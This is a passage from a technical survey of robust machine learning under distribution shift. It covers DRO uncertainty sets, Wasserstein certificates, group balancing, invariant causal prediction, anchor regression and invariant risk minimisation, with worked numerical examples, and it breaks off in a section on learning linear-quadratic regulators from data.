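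$$\sup_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,\ell-\eta)\big]\right\}$$

Here Q ranges over all subpopulations with a share of at least α, and η is now a threshold on the loss. In the example with α = 0.2, the best threshold is 0.1. Only the 10% with a loss of 0.6 exceed it, by 0.5 each, and the formula gives 0.1 + (0.1 × 0.5)/0.2 = 0.35. Financial analysts call this quantity conditional value at risk.

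Hashimoto and colleagues used a different set, which contains every distribution Q within a given chi-squared divergence of the data distribution P:

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\right)^2\right] \;\le\; r, \qquad r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)^2$$

The ratio dQ/dP is the factor by which Q raises or lowers the weight of each example. They proved that for α below one half, the worst distribution in this set has an average loss at least as high as that of any group with a share of at least α. The set is larger than it needs to be. With α = 0.2 the radius r is 16, so the set includes the distribution that puts all the weight on the worst-off tenth, which has a divergence of only 9. This makes the bound 0.6 instead of 0.35. A radius of 1/α − 1 = 4 would still include every group of the required size and would lower the bound to 0.45.

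The chi-squared set is easy to train on. The program picks a threshold, ignores every example whose loss is below it and minimises the squared excess above it for the rest, which works with ordinary stochastic gradient methods. Developers have only a sample of their users, so they need to know how far the worst case in the sample can be from the worst case in the population. Duchi and Namkoong bound this difference with high probability for a family of such sets in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018).

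Hashimoto and colleagues were particularly concerned about systems that developers retrain on their current users. People who get poor results tend to leave, so the next training set contains fewer people like them, and results for those who remain in that group get worse still. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ERM started out fair, but random fluctuations left one group with almost no users after 500 rounds. With DRO, the smaller group's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

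They also ran an experiment in which 1,000 online workers retyped tweets with the help of simple word-prediction models. They had trained the models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, in varying proportions. They then used the workers' answers to simulate how the user base would evolve. For users writing African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight decline for the other group. The workers' comments suggest that they valued good completions of slang more than completions of common words, so the gain may come partly from a mismatch between the training loss and what people wanted.

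### The charge that DRO is too conservative

A worst-case bound over all subpopulations also covers subpopulations that correspond to no real group. Suppose the losses of 0.6 in the example above are random, and every person has a 10% chance of one on each use. Everyone's expected loss is then 0.15, and no accent, region or age group does worse than any other. But the formula still gives 0.6 for the worst tenth, because that tenth consists of whichever examples happened to go badly.

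Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, call this version of DRO "frequently too conservative". Their remedy is to average the loss over the possible outcomes Y for each input X before looking for the worst subpopulation:

$$\sup_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\mid X\big]\Big]$$

In the example of random losses, this gives 0.15. But the inner average is hard to estimate, because most datasets contain only one outcome for each input. Duchi and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses, and even then the error they can guarantee shrinks very slowly when inputs have many dimensions. The method also assumes that the same input has the same distribution of outcomes in every group. Duchi and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in predicting whether offenders will commit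 another crime, if the data record the type of crime but not income or location. Allowing for such hidden variables makes the bound looser again.

Hashimoto and colleagues discuss a further difficulty with classification, raised by Hu and colleagues (2018), who found that if the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the worst-case distribution consists entirely of misclassified examples. A classifier that is wrong for 5% of people is wrong for a quarter of the worst-off fifth, and one that is wrong for 4% is wrong for a fifth of it. Until the whole subpopulation consists of errors, the worst-case error is the average error divided by α (here one fifth), so it ranks classifiers in the same order as the average. Training with a smoother loss avoids this exact correspondence, but the example shows how little protection a group may get from a set defined without regard to what the group's members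 have in common.

DRO also magnifies the influence of bad data. Statisticians traditionally make estimates robust by discarding outliers, while DRO gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that someone could add corrupted examples that look just like a struggling minority, and they do not recommend their method for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions.

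The criticism that distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is too conservative is therefore fair for broad uncertainty sets. It is much weaker for group DRO, because the worst case is always a group that someone had a reason to define, although this requires group labels.

### Wasserstein DRO

The uncertainty sets so far contain only reweightings of the original examples, so none includes an image that the original distribution could not produce. Wasserstein DRO allows the examples themselves to change. Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of turning example z₀ into z, such as half the squared distance between them. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within distance ρ of the data.

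Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, showed how to train some networks against such a set. They replaced the limit ρ with a penalty γ on the cost, which turns the worst case into a separate problem for each example:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_{z}\,\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

An adversary may move the example any distance, but γ times a measure of that distance is subtracted from the loss it maximizes. As in adversarial training, the program searches for the best move by gradient ascent, which may stop at a local maximum, and then updates the network on the moved example.

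A large penalty removes this problem if the loss is smooth. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards by at most L in any direction, and subtracting γ times half the squared distance reduces this curvature by γ. If γ is greater than L, the penalized loss curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly.

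The penalty also leads to a certificate. By a duality theorem, the worst case over the Wasserstein set is the smallest value of γρ plus the average of φ_γ, over all choices of γ. Any single γ therefore gives an upper bound:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)\big]$$

The true distribution P₀ is unknown, so the computed certificate uses the training data and adds an allowance for sampling error.

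A one-dimensional example shows how close the bound can be to the true worst case. Let the loss be z²/2, so that L = 1, and let z² average 1 in the data, so that the expected loss is 0.5. With γ = 2, the adversary does best by doubling each z₀, which makes φ_γ equal to z₀² and the certificate equal to 2ρ + 1. The average transport cost of these moves is 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, the certificate is 2, exactly the expected loss after the moves. At ρ = 0.1, it is 1.2, while the true worst case is about 1.05. With γ below 1, the loss would grow faster than the penalty as the adversary moved z farther, so φ_γ would be infinite.

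This certificate bounds the average loss over a population. Unlike the certificates for MNIST and ImageNet, it does not prove that any particular image keeps its label. It also requires a smooth network, which excludes the ReLU networks of the earlier sections because a ReLU's slope jumps at zero. Sinha and colleagues proved that the inner problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks and recommended smooth alternatives. Even for a smooth network, L is hard to determine, so they suggest checking the curvature at each training example, which is only an approximate test. If γ is too small, gradient ascent may miss the global maximum, and the computed number is then no longer an upper bound.

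The method is tractable only for small to moderate shifts, because it needs a large γ, which corresponds to a small ρ. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about as long as other forms of adversarial training.

### Balancing the data instead

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested whether group DRO was better than much simpler methods. The simplest method discards images until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains normally. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Another method keeps all the data but samples from each group equally often. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

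| Dataset | ERM | Equal groups by discarding | Equal groups by resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 79.7 | 85.6 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 67.6 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 61.3 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 69.9 |

On three of the four datasets, balancing did about as well as group DRO, and the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Discarding data was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39.

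The ERM results weaken the original comparison just as much. Sagawa and colleagues' tuned ERM network reached 63.7% on the worst Waterbirds group, 28 points behind their best group DRO network. In Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, the difference was less than 2 points. Both teams chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, over a wider range. Much of group DRO's apparent advantage on Waterbirds probably came from less thorough tuning of ERM.

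The exception is MultiNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" are a misleading clue because they appear more often in contradictions. Few examples contain them, so the clue is weak, and balancing the six groups by discarding data would leave 9,126 of 206,175 examples. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect that group DRO does better here because it can adjust the weights gradually and keep all the data.

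Discarding data probably helps for the same reason that regularisation does. Once a linear classifier separates the training data, training without regularisation moves it towards the widest margin, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Removing some of those examples therefore changes the boundary, but reweighting them does not. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues considered only weakly regularised networks, group DRO lost 10.3 points on average, while networks trained on groups equalised by discarding data lost 1.5. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves for such linear classifiers that balancing the groups reduces worst-group error if the data have heavy tails (extreme examples are fairly common). A larger group then contains more extreme examples and can pull the boundary towards the spurious feature.

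Every method relied on group labels in some way. When the researchers chose settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it, and asked whether these benchmarks represent a real problem.

### Shifts that nobody designed

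Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) addressed that question with *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. The datasets include tissue slides from different hospitals, photographs from wildlife cameras in different places, and satellite images from different years and regions. On every dataset, models trained with ERM performed substantially worse on the shifted data than on data similar to their training data. Existing methods for handling shifts, including group DRO, did not close the gap.

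Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested whether image classifiers that withstand artificial changes also withstand natural ones. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The artificial changes included noise, simulated weather and adversarial examples, and the natural ones included newly collected photographs. A more accurate model usually does better on any test set, so they looked for models that did better on the new photographs than their accuracy on the standard test set would predict. Models that were robust to artificial changes often had little or no such advantage. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped in several cases, but large gaps remained between accuracy on the standard test set and on the new photographs.

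This evidence removes a common reason for caring about small perturbations, the hope that a network that resists them will also cope better with the world in general, though it doesn't contradict any certificate. A developer who expects data from new hospitals or cameras has more reason to collect varied data than to enlarge a certified radius.

### Error in the actual target environment

Theorists were slow to study the loss under one particular new distribution, which is what such a developer cares about. Much of their work concerned data without any shift. For example, Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bounded how far a DRO model falls short of the best available model on the original distribution. If the uncertainty set contains that distribution, the shortfall is at most the difference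 between the best model's worst-case loss and its loss on the original distribution. The bound thus does not depend on how many other models were available. They also note that robust training often, but not always, reduced average performance in earlier experiments.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, consider a model that trains on one distribution and meets another, at a Wasserstein distance D. Let K be the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input. They bound the model's excess loss over the best possible in the new environment by

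$$\text{ERM: } K D + C \qquad\qquad \text{DRO: } K\max(0,\,D-r) + R(r) + C'$$

where r is the radius of the DRO set. C and C′ cover sampling error and the difference between the best losses achievable in the two environments. Enlarging the set brings it closer to the new distribution, which lowers the first term of the DRO bound until r reaches D. But it also raises R(r), the price of guarding against shifts that do not happen. Earlier bounds only got worse as r grew, so they could not explain why anyone would choose a large set.

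The theory thus makes the charge of conservatism precise, since a set is too large when R(r) grows faster than the first term falls. Proving that DRO beats ERM would require a lower bound on the error, because both formulas are upper bounds. Li and colleagues give an example in which ERM's error does grow in proportion to D.

They also analyse robust satisficing, a newer method in which the designer sets an acceptable loss and the program minimises how quickly the loss can exceed it as the distribution shifts. Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that, for certain convex problems, this method and DRO produce the same solutions under suitable settings. DRO has the better bound when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, while robust satisficing can do better when the designer knows the direction and underestimates the size by enough. In a stock-planning problem where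 demand was sure to rise by an uncertain amount, robust satisficing led to lower costs than DRO if ordering in advance was cheap and the planner badly underestimated the rise.

Li and colleagues point out that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible from the training sample alone. It requires further information about what may change. In Waterbirds, the group labels provided this information. Data from several hospitals or countries can also provide it by showing which relations stay the same across them.

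## Coloured MNIST: the worst case over causal interventions

Coloured MNIST is a version of the MNIST digits in which colour predicts the label well in the training data but is misleading in the test data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to test a method that compares several training environments and keeps only the relations that hold in all of them. Methods based on invariance aim to handle environments that no mixture of the training data could produce, whereas group DRO protects only against new mixtures of known groups.

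The uncertainty set here is a set of interventions. In a structural causal model, each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention changes one or more of these equations and leaves the others unchanged.

### A shift in one variable

Suppose a doctor wants to predict the severity of an illness, Y, from two measurements. X₁ is the dose of the toxin that caused the illness, and X₂ is a blood reading that rises with its severity:

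$$Y = X_1 + N_1, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2 + \delta$$

X₁ and the noise terms N₁ and N₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The shift δ is 0 in the hospital that supplied the training data. Elsewhere, a differently calibrated machine may shift every reading by up to A in either direction. This is an intervention on X₂ that doesn't affect the illness.

Consider predictors that give weight 1 − w to X₁ and w to X₂. (If the weights did not add up to 1, variation in X₁ would only add to the error.) The prediction misses Y by (1 − w)N₁ − w(N₂ + δ), so the expected squared error is

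$$(1-w)^2 + w^2(1+\delta^2)$$

which is largest when δ is A or −A. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight and its worst-case error:

$$w = \frac{1}{2+A^2}, \qquad \text{worst error} = \frac{1+A^2}{2+A^2}$$

With A = 0, this is ordinary regression, which gives both measurements a weight of ½.

| Largest shift A | Best weight on X₂ | Its worst error | Its error without a shift | Worst error of ordinary regression |
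|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 25.50 |

The causal predictor uses only X₁, and its error is 1 under every shift. Its worst-case error is lower than that of ordinary regression only if A exceeds about 1.4. For any finite A, some other predictor has a worst-case error at least slightly lower than both.

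### Unlimited interventions and the search for causes

As A grows without limit, the best weight on X₂ falls to zero. Bühlmann states the general result that the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error when interventions may be arbitrarily strong but do not change the mechanism that produces Y.

To use this result, one has to know the causes. Economists had long known that causal relations are invariant. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, worked in the opposite direction, from invariance to causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

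1. For every subset of the candidate variables, test whether the distribution of Y given those variables is the same in every environment. In the linear version, this means the same regression coefficients and the same spread of errors.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

Suppose a second hospital has patients whose doses are 1 higher on average and a machine that adds another 1 to each reading. The average severity differs between the hospitals, so the empty subset fails. X₂ alone and the two variables together also fail, because the machine has changed how readings relate to severity. Only X₁ passes, so the method reports it as a cause. If the second hospital differed only in its machine, the distribution of Y would be the same at both hospitals and the empty subset would pass too. The empty subset contains no variables, so the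 method would report nothing.

This caution gives the method a guarantee. If S* is the set of true causes and each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the reported set Ŝ satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat S \subseteq S^*\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee follows because the true set of causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and it then contains every variable common to all the subsets that pass. It holds however similar the environments are, but similar environments make the method more likely to report no causes, and a single environment is never enough to identify them.

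An experiment on yeast shows how cautious this is in practice. Bühlmann describes data on the activity of 6,170 genes, with 160 measurements from normal yeast and 1,479 from strains with one gene deleted. When used to find the direct causes of each gene's activity, invariant causal prediction selected eight of about 38 million possible links. Six of the eight matched strong effects in deletion experiments held back for checking. In a related ranking exercise, most rival methods did no better than random guessing.

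The guarantee assumes that the environments don't act directly on Y and that no hidden variable influences both Y and its predictors. If the environments do act on Y, typically every subset fails with enough data, and the method again returns nothing. If there is such a hidden variable, the method may return an indirect cause.

### Anchor regression

Real shifts have a limited size, so protection against unlimited ones costs accuracy for no benefit. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, let the user choose how large a shift to prepare for. Their method needs an anchor, an observed variable that may affect the others but that none of them affects, such as the hospital or the experimental batch. Write Z for the anchor and P_Z for the part of a quantity that a linear function of Z can predict. Anchor regression picks the coefficients b that minimise

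$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((I-P_Z)(Y-X^{\top}b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_Z(Y-X^{\top}b)\big)^2\big]$$

The first term measures the part of the prediction error that is unrelated to the anchor, and the second measures the part that varies systematically with it, for instance from hospital to hospital. With γ = 1 the sum is the ordinary squared error. A larger γ penalises the second part more heavily.

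Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that for linear causal models, including ones with hidden variables and feedback, this sum is exactly a worst-case error:

$$\text{objective}(b) = \sup_{v\in C_\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^{\top}b)^2\big], \qquad C_\gamma=\big\{v:\; vv^{\top}\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[ZZ^{\top}]\,M^{\top}\big\}$$

Here v lists the shifts applied to the variables, M describes how the anchor moved them in training, and ⪯ means that the right-hand matrix minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. The set contains shifts in the directions the anchor produced in training, up to √γ times their typical size.

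To apply this to the blood readings, suppose half the training data come from a hospital whose machine reads 1 too high and half from one whose machine reads 1 too low. The anchor then contributes w² to the squared error, and the objective becomes (1 − w)² + w²(1 + γ). With γ = A², this equals the worst-case error derived above, so anchor regression gives X₂ the weight 1/(2 + A²) without anyone specifying which variable causes which.

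The theorem is exact, unlike the convex relaxations for neural networks, but it applies to the true distribution and assumes a linear model. The method also cannot protect against shifts in directions along which the training environments did not differ.

One of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples has a hidden variable H:

$$X = Z + H + N_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + N_Y$$

The anchor Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the other variables have mean 0 and variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but ordinary regression gives about 1.67 because it attributes some of H's influence to X. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives about 1.29. If an intervention sets Z to 1.8, the squared errors are 4.66 for ordinary regression, 5 for the causal coefficient and 4.28 for anchor regression. The causal coefficient has a lower error than anchor regression only for shifts above about 3.5.

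In another example, the shift acts on the hidden variable, and the causal coefficient does worse than both other methods at every size of shift. Knowing the true causal effect therefore does not guarantee robust prediction when something other than the predictors may change. Anchor regression allows the anchor to act on Y or on hidden variables. The data then no longer determine the causal coefficient, but the worst-case theorem still holds.

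### Invariant risk minimisation

These methods start from a list of meaningful variables, which an image does not provide. No single pixel causes a picture to show a seven. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed to learn the variables as well. In invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a network Φ turns the image into features, and a final classifier c turns the features into a prediction. With R^e for the expected loss in environment e, the problem is

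$$\min_{\Phi,\,c}\;\sum_{e} R^e(c\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c\in\arg\min_{\bar c}R^e(\bar c\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires one classifier, given the features, to be the best in every environment. If the features included colour and the link between colour and label varied, the best classifier would differ between environments.

Solving one optimisation inside another is hard, so the practical version fixes the final classifier as multiplication by 1 and makes Φ produce the whole prediction:

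$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{ds}R^e(s\,\Phi)\Big|_{s=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The penalty is zero when scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not lower the loss in any environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

The blood readings show how the penalty can find the causal predictor. Take one environment with no shift and one with δ = 1, and let the prediction be aX₁ + bX₂. Half of the derivative in the penalty is

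$$(a+b)(a+b-1)+b(b-1)+b^2(1+\delta^2)$$

This must be zero in both environments. The two expressions differ by b², so b must be 0, and a is then either 0 or 1. The loss is lower at a = 1, the causal predictor, whose error stays at 1 for a shift of any size. Minimising the larger of the two training errors, as DRO would, gives X₂ a weight of ⅓, and a shift of 10 then raises the error to 11.7.

Coloured MNIST has the same structure, with the digit's shape as X₁, the label as Y and the colour as X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then switched the labels of a random 25% of the images, so shape can predict at most 75% of the labels. They coloured each image red or green to match its label, but reversed the colour for 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Colour alone therefore predicts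 80% or 90% of the training labels but only 10% of the test labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

ERM relied on colour and did far worse than guessing. IRM came within about six points of a network trained without colour, although it had to identify colour as the misleading feature from only the difference between 80% and 90%.

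The success of IRM depended on how the designers had set up the environments. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes another coloured MNIST, with two colours per label, on which IRM did no better than ERM, even when run with its inventors' own code. In one version, each environment had a fixed colour for each label. In another, one environment mixed each label's two colours 60 to 40, and the other mixed them 40 to 60. If the labels shared no colours, a network could classify every training image perfectly by colour. Perfect predictions are invariant across environments, so IRM's penalty would not discourage the network from relying on colour.

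### Too few environments

IRM can offer a worst-case guarantee only if invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all the environments in the uncertainty set. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that it does for linear models, if there are enough training environments and they vary enough. The number required grows with the number of input dimensions. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments were enough in their experiments. They did not prove the result for nonlinear models.

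Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which a label of 1 or −1 determines the average values of two groups of features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while environmental features have averages and variances that change with the environment. The analysis assumes unlimited training data, so any failure comes from the method rather than from a small sample.

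In the linear case, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only environmental features can achieve a lower training loss than the best invariant one. Roughly, each environment adds one condition that the solution must satisfy, and with too few conditions the solution can still use unwanted features. The blood readings have one environmental feature, so they needed two environments. A photograph may have thousands of such features, while a typical dataset has only a handful of environments.

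Adding training environments doesn't solve the problem for nonlinear models unless the environments roughly cover the range of possible ones. In high dimensions, the features from each environment concentrate in a small region around their average. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a nonlinear predictor can behave like the best invariant predictor inside those regions, where the penalty applies, and like ERM everywhere else, while remaining almost optimal by IRM's measure. If a new environment reverses the relation between the environmental features and the label, this predictor's accuracy can fall almost to zero.

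They also extended their theorems to several methods proposed as improvements on IRM. The theorems prove that a bad solution exists, so a model can achieve a low value of the IRM objective and still fail in a new environment. But the proof doesn't show that gradient descent will find such a solution, and on Coloured MNIST it evidently did not.

### What the practical penalty misses

The practical IRM penalty can accept a predictor that is not invariant, even in very simple problems with unlimited data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) traces this to the difference between the full IRM problem, where the final classifier can be any function, and the practical version, which only checks whether rescaling the prediction would help.

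A small change to Coloured MNIST is enough to produce the failure. Code the shape group D, the colour C and the label Y as 1 or −1, use squared error, and switch the labels of 10% of the images instead of 25%. Now consider the predictor

$$f = 0.625\,D + 0.331\,C$$

If colour agrees with the label in a share p of the images, E[f²] and E[fY] both equal 0.5 + 0.331(2p − 1). Half of the derivative in the penalty is the difference between them, so the penalty is zero for every p. Yet the predictor uses colour. Its squared errors in the two training environments are 0.30 and 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the best predictor based on shape alone, so practical IRM prefers it. In the test environment, its error rises to 0.76, not far below the 0.85 of ERM. (Its sign always follows the shape, so a program that used only the sign would still classify 90% of images correctly.)

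This predictor would not be a valid solution to the full IRM problem. When shape and colour disagree, the average label given the prediction differs between the training environments, and a nonlinear classifier could exploit the difference. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned that a linear check might give non-invariant predictors a penalty of zero, but left the question open. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports further experiments on Coloured MNIST in which colour was the invariant feature and the digit the unreliable one. The practical method failed most clearly in these experiments.

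Hidden variables cause another kind of failure. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, simulated data in which X₂ causes Y, X₁ is a consequence, and a hidden variable affects both X₂ and Y. The correct coefficients for X₁ and X₂ were 0 and 1, but ERM estimated 0.91 and −1.02, and IRM did little better with 0.75 and −0.76.

With a hidden variable, the gradient of the causal predictor's error is not zero, so a penalty that pushes it towards zero moves training away from that predictor. Under Bellot and van der Schaar's assumptions, the gradient is still equal in all environments. They therefore required equality instead of zero, and obtained 0.01 and 0.95. Their practical method penalises differences between the gradients, and increasing the penalty's weight moves the solution from ERM towards the causal predictor. This fixes one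 fault of IRM, but the equality condition also needs enough environments to single out one solution.

### ERM as a competitor

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to develop IRM, tested it alongside other methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They built DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets, and gave every method the same networks and amount of tuning. Carefully tuned ERM did about as well as the best specialised methods. They also argued that a method for new environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, such as λ in IRM, because a developer has no data from the new environment to choose them with.

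The original IRM paper partly explains this result. People usually label images by looking at them, so the image causes the label. This relation tends to be stable across environments, so ERM has a good chance of learning it from enough varied data. Arjovsky and colleagues expected invariance to help more when the input is a consequence of the target, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

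Nastl and Hardt tested the causal hypothesis in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). They identified the variables that plausibly cause the outcome in 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, on subjects such as health, employment and education. On every task, models that used all the variables were more accurate than models restricted to the causes, both in the original setting and in new ones.

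This is consistent with the causal worst-case theorem, which concerns interventions of unlimited strength. In the hospital example, ordinary regression beats the causal predictor for every shift below 1.4. Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that the differences between real states, years or populations are often small enough for ordinary regression to do better. These results weaken the practical case for causal predictors, whose advantage depends on shifts that are large and leave the outcome's own mechanism unchanged.

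### Bounded and partly known shifts

Recent work has concentrated on shifts of limited size. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, extended guarantees like that of anchor regression to some nonlinear models. They assume that an unknown transformation of the inputs makes the causal relations linear. A neural network first learns the transformation, and a linear method then minimises

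$$R^0(b)+\gamma\sum_e \omega_e\big(R^e(b)-R^0(b)\big)$$

on the transformed data, where R⁰ is the error in an unshifted reference environment and the weights ω_e add up to 1. As in anchor regression, γ sets the size of the shifts, but this version covers changes in variance as well as in the mean. The guarantee holds only if the network recovers the true transformation up to a linear change of coordinates, which requires further assumptions about the data. Those assumptions are much harder to check for photographs than for the synthetic and single-cell data on which Sola and colleagues tested the method.

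Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study the case where the training environments leave the causal model uncertain. They compute a predictor's worst-case error under every linear causal model that fits the training data, and choose the predictor that minimises the largest of these errors.

The blood readings show what this uncertainty costs. If the doctor has data only from the hospital without a shift, a rival model fits them exactly as well:

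$$Y = \tfrac12 X_1+\tfrac12 X_2+\text{noise}$$

In the rival model, X₂ is a cause of the illness rather than a consequence, so a real change in X₂ also changes Y. If this model is correct, ordinary regression is the causal predictor, and its error is 0.5 for every shift. With A = 10, its worst error under the original model is 25.5. Using X₁ alone is no safer, because its worst error under the rival model is 26. If these two models are the only candidates, the best compromise gives X₂ a weight of ¼ and has a worst error of 6.9. Data from one hospital with a shifted machine would show whether severity changes with the reading. If it doesn't, the doctor can reduce the worst error to 0.99.

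Kostin and colleagues proved that existing methods, which ignore this uncertainty, are not optimal when test shifts are in directions that the training environments did not cover. Their own method generalised better on gene-expression data, and the existing methods fell further behind it as the share of test data from unseen environments rose. Their proof that the new method is optimal covers only the linear model.

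## The linear-quadratic regulator: controlling a system known only from data

The doctor's prediction in the previous section does not affect the next patient's readings. But a controller, like the ACAS Xu networks, works in a closed loop, where each action affects the next input. The effects of an error in its model of the system can therefore grow at every step until the system becomes unstable.

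The simplest standard problem of this kind is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). It is the LQG problem from the first section with a state that the controller can measure exactly:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

Here x is the state (a position and a velocity, say), u is the control input and w is random noise. The cost is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q penalises distance from the target and R penalises effort. If the engineer knows the matrices A and B, the best controller multiplies the current state by a fixed gain K:

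$$u_t = -Kx_t, \qquad K = (R+B^{\top}PB)^{-1}B^{\top}PA, \qquad P = Q + A^{\top}PA - A^{\top}PBK$$

A computer can quickly solve the last equation, the Riccati equation. The problem becomes difficult when the engineer has to estimate A and B from data.

### One gain for every candidate system

Suppose a system has a single state that follows x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t), leaving out the noise, and the controller sets u(t) = −kx(t). Each step then multiplies the state by a − k, so a guarantee that the state decays to zero requires a − k to lie between −1 and 1.

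Suppose the data show that a lies between 0.9 and 1.3. The lowest candidate requires k to be below 1.9 and the highest requires it to be above 0.3. Every gain between 0.3 and 1.9 stabilises all the candidates, so the engineer doesn't need to know which one is real. With less data, a might lie anywhere between −0.1 and 2.3. The lowest candidate would then require a gain below 0.9 and the highest a gain above 1.3, so no fixed gain would stabilise both.

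A controller with memory can still succeed here. The rule u(t) = −1.1x(t) − 0.5x(t−1) stabilises the system for every constant a between −0.4 and 2.6. But if a could change from step to step within the wide interval, no controller would be safe. Whatever u is, the two ends of the interval give next states 2.4|x| apart, so at least one of them is at least 1.2 times as far from zero as x.

### From trials to a robust controller

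By 2017 reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error, had surpassed people at video games and Go, and engineers wanted to use it on physical machines. Reinforcement learning traditionally adapted well to new situations but lacked formal guarantees, while control theory gave guarantees but started from a given model (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Learning in Robotics*). In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) tried to connect the two on the LQR problem by asking how good a controller can be if the engineer knows the system only from N trials.

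Their method, Coarse-ID control, begins by running each trial from the state zero with random inputs. Ordinary least squares then gives estimates Â and B̂. The measurements within a trial depend on each other, which makes the estimation error hard to analyse, so the proof uses only the last step of each trial. With n state variables, p inputs, noise of standard deviation σ_w and test inputs of standard deviation σ_u, the error in B̂ satisfies

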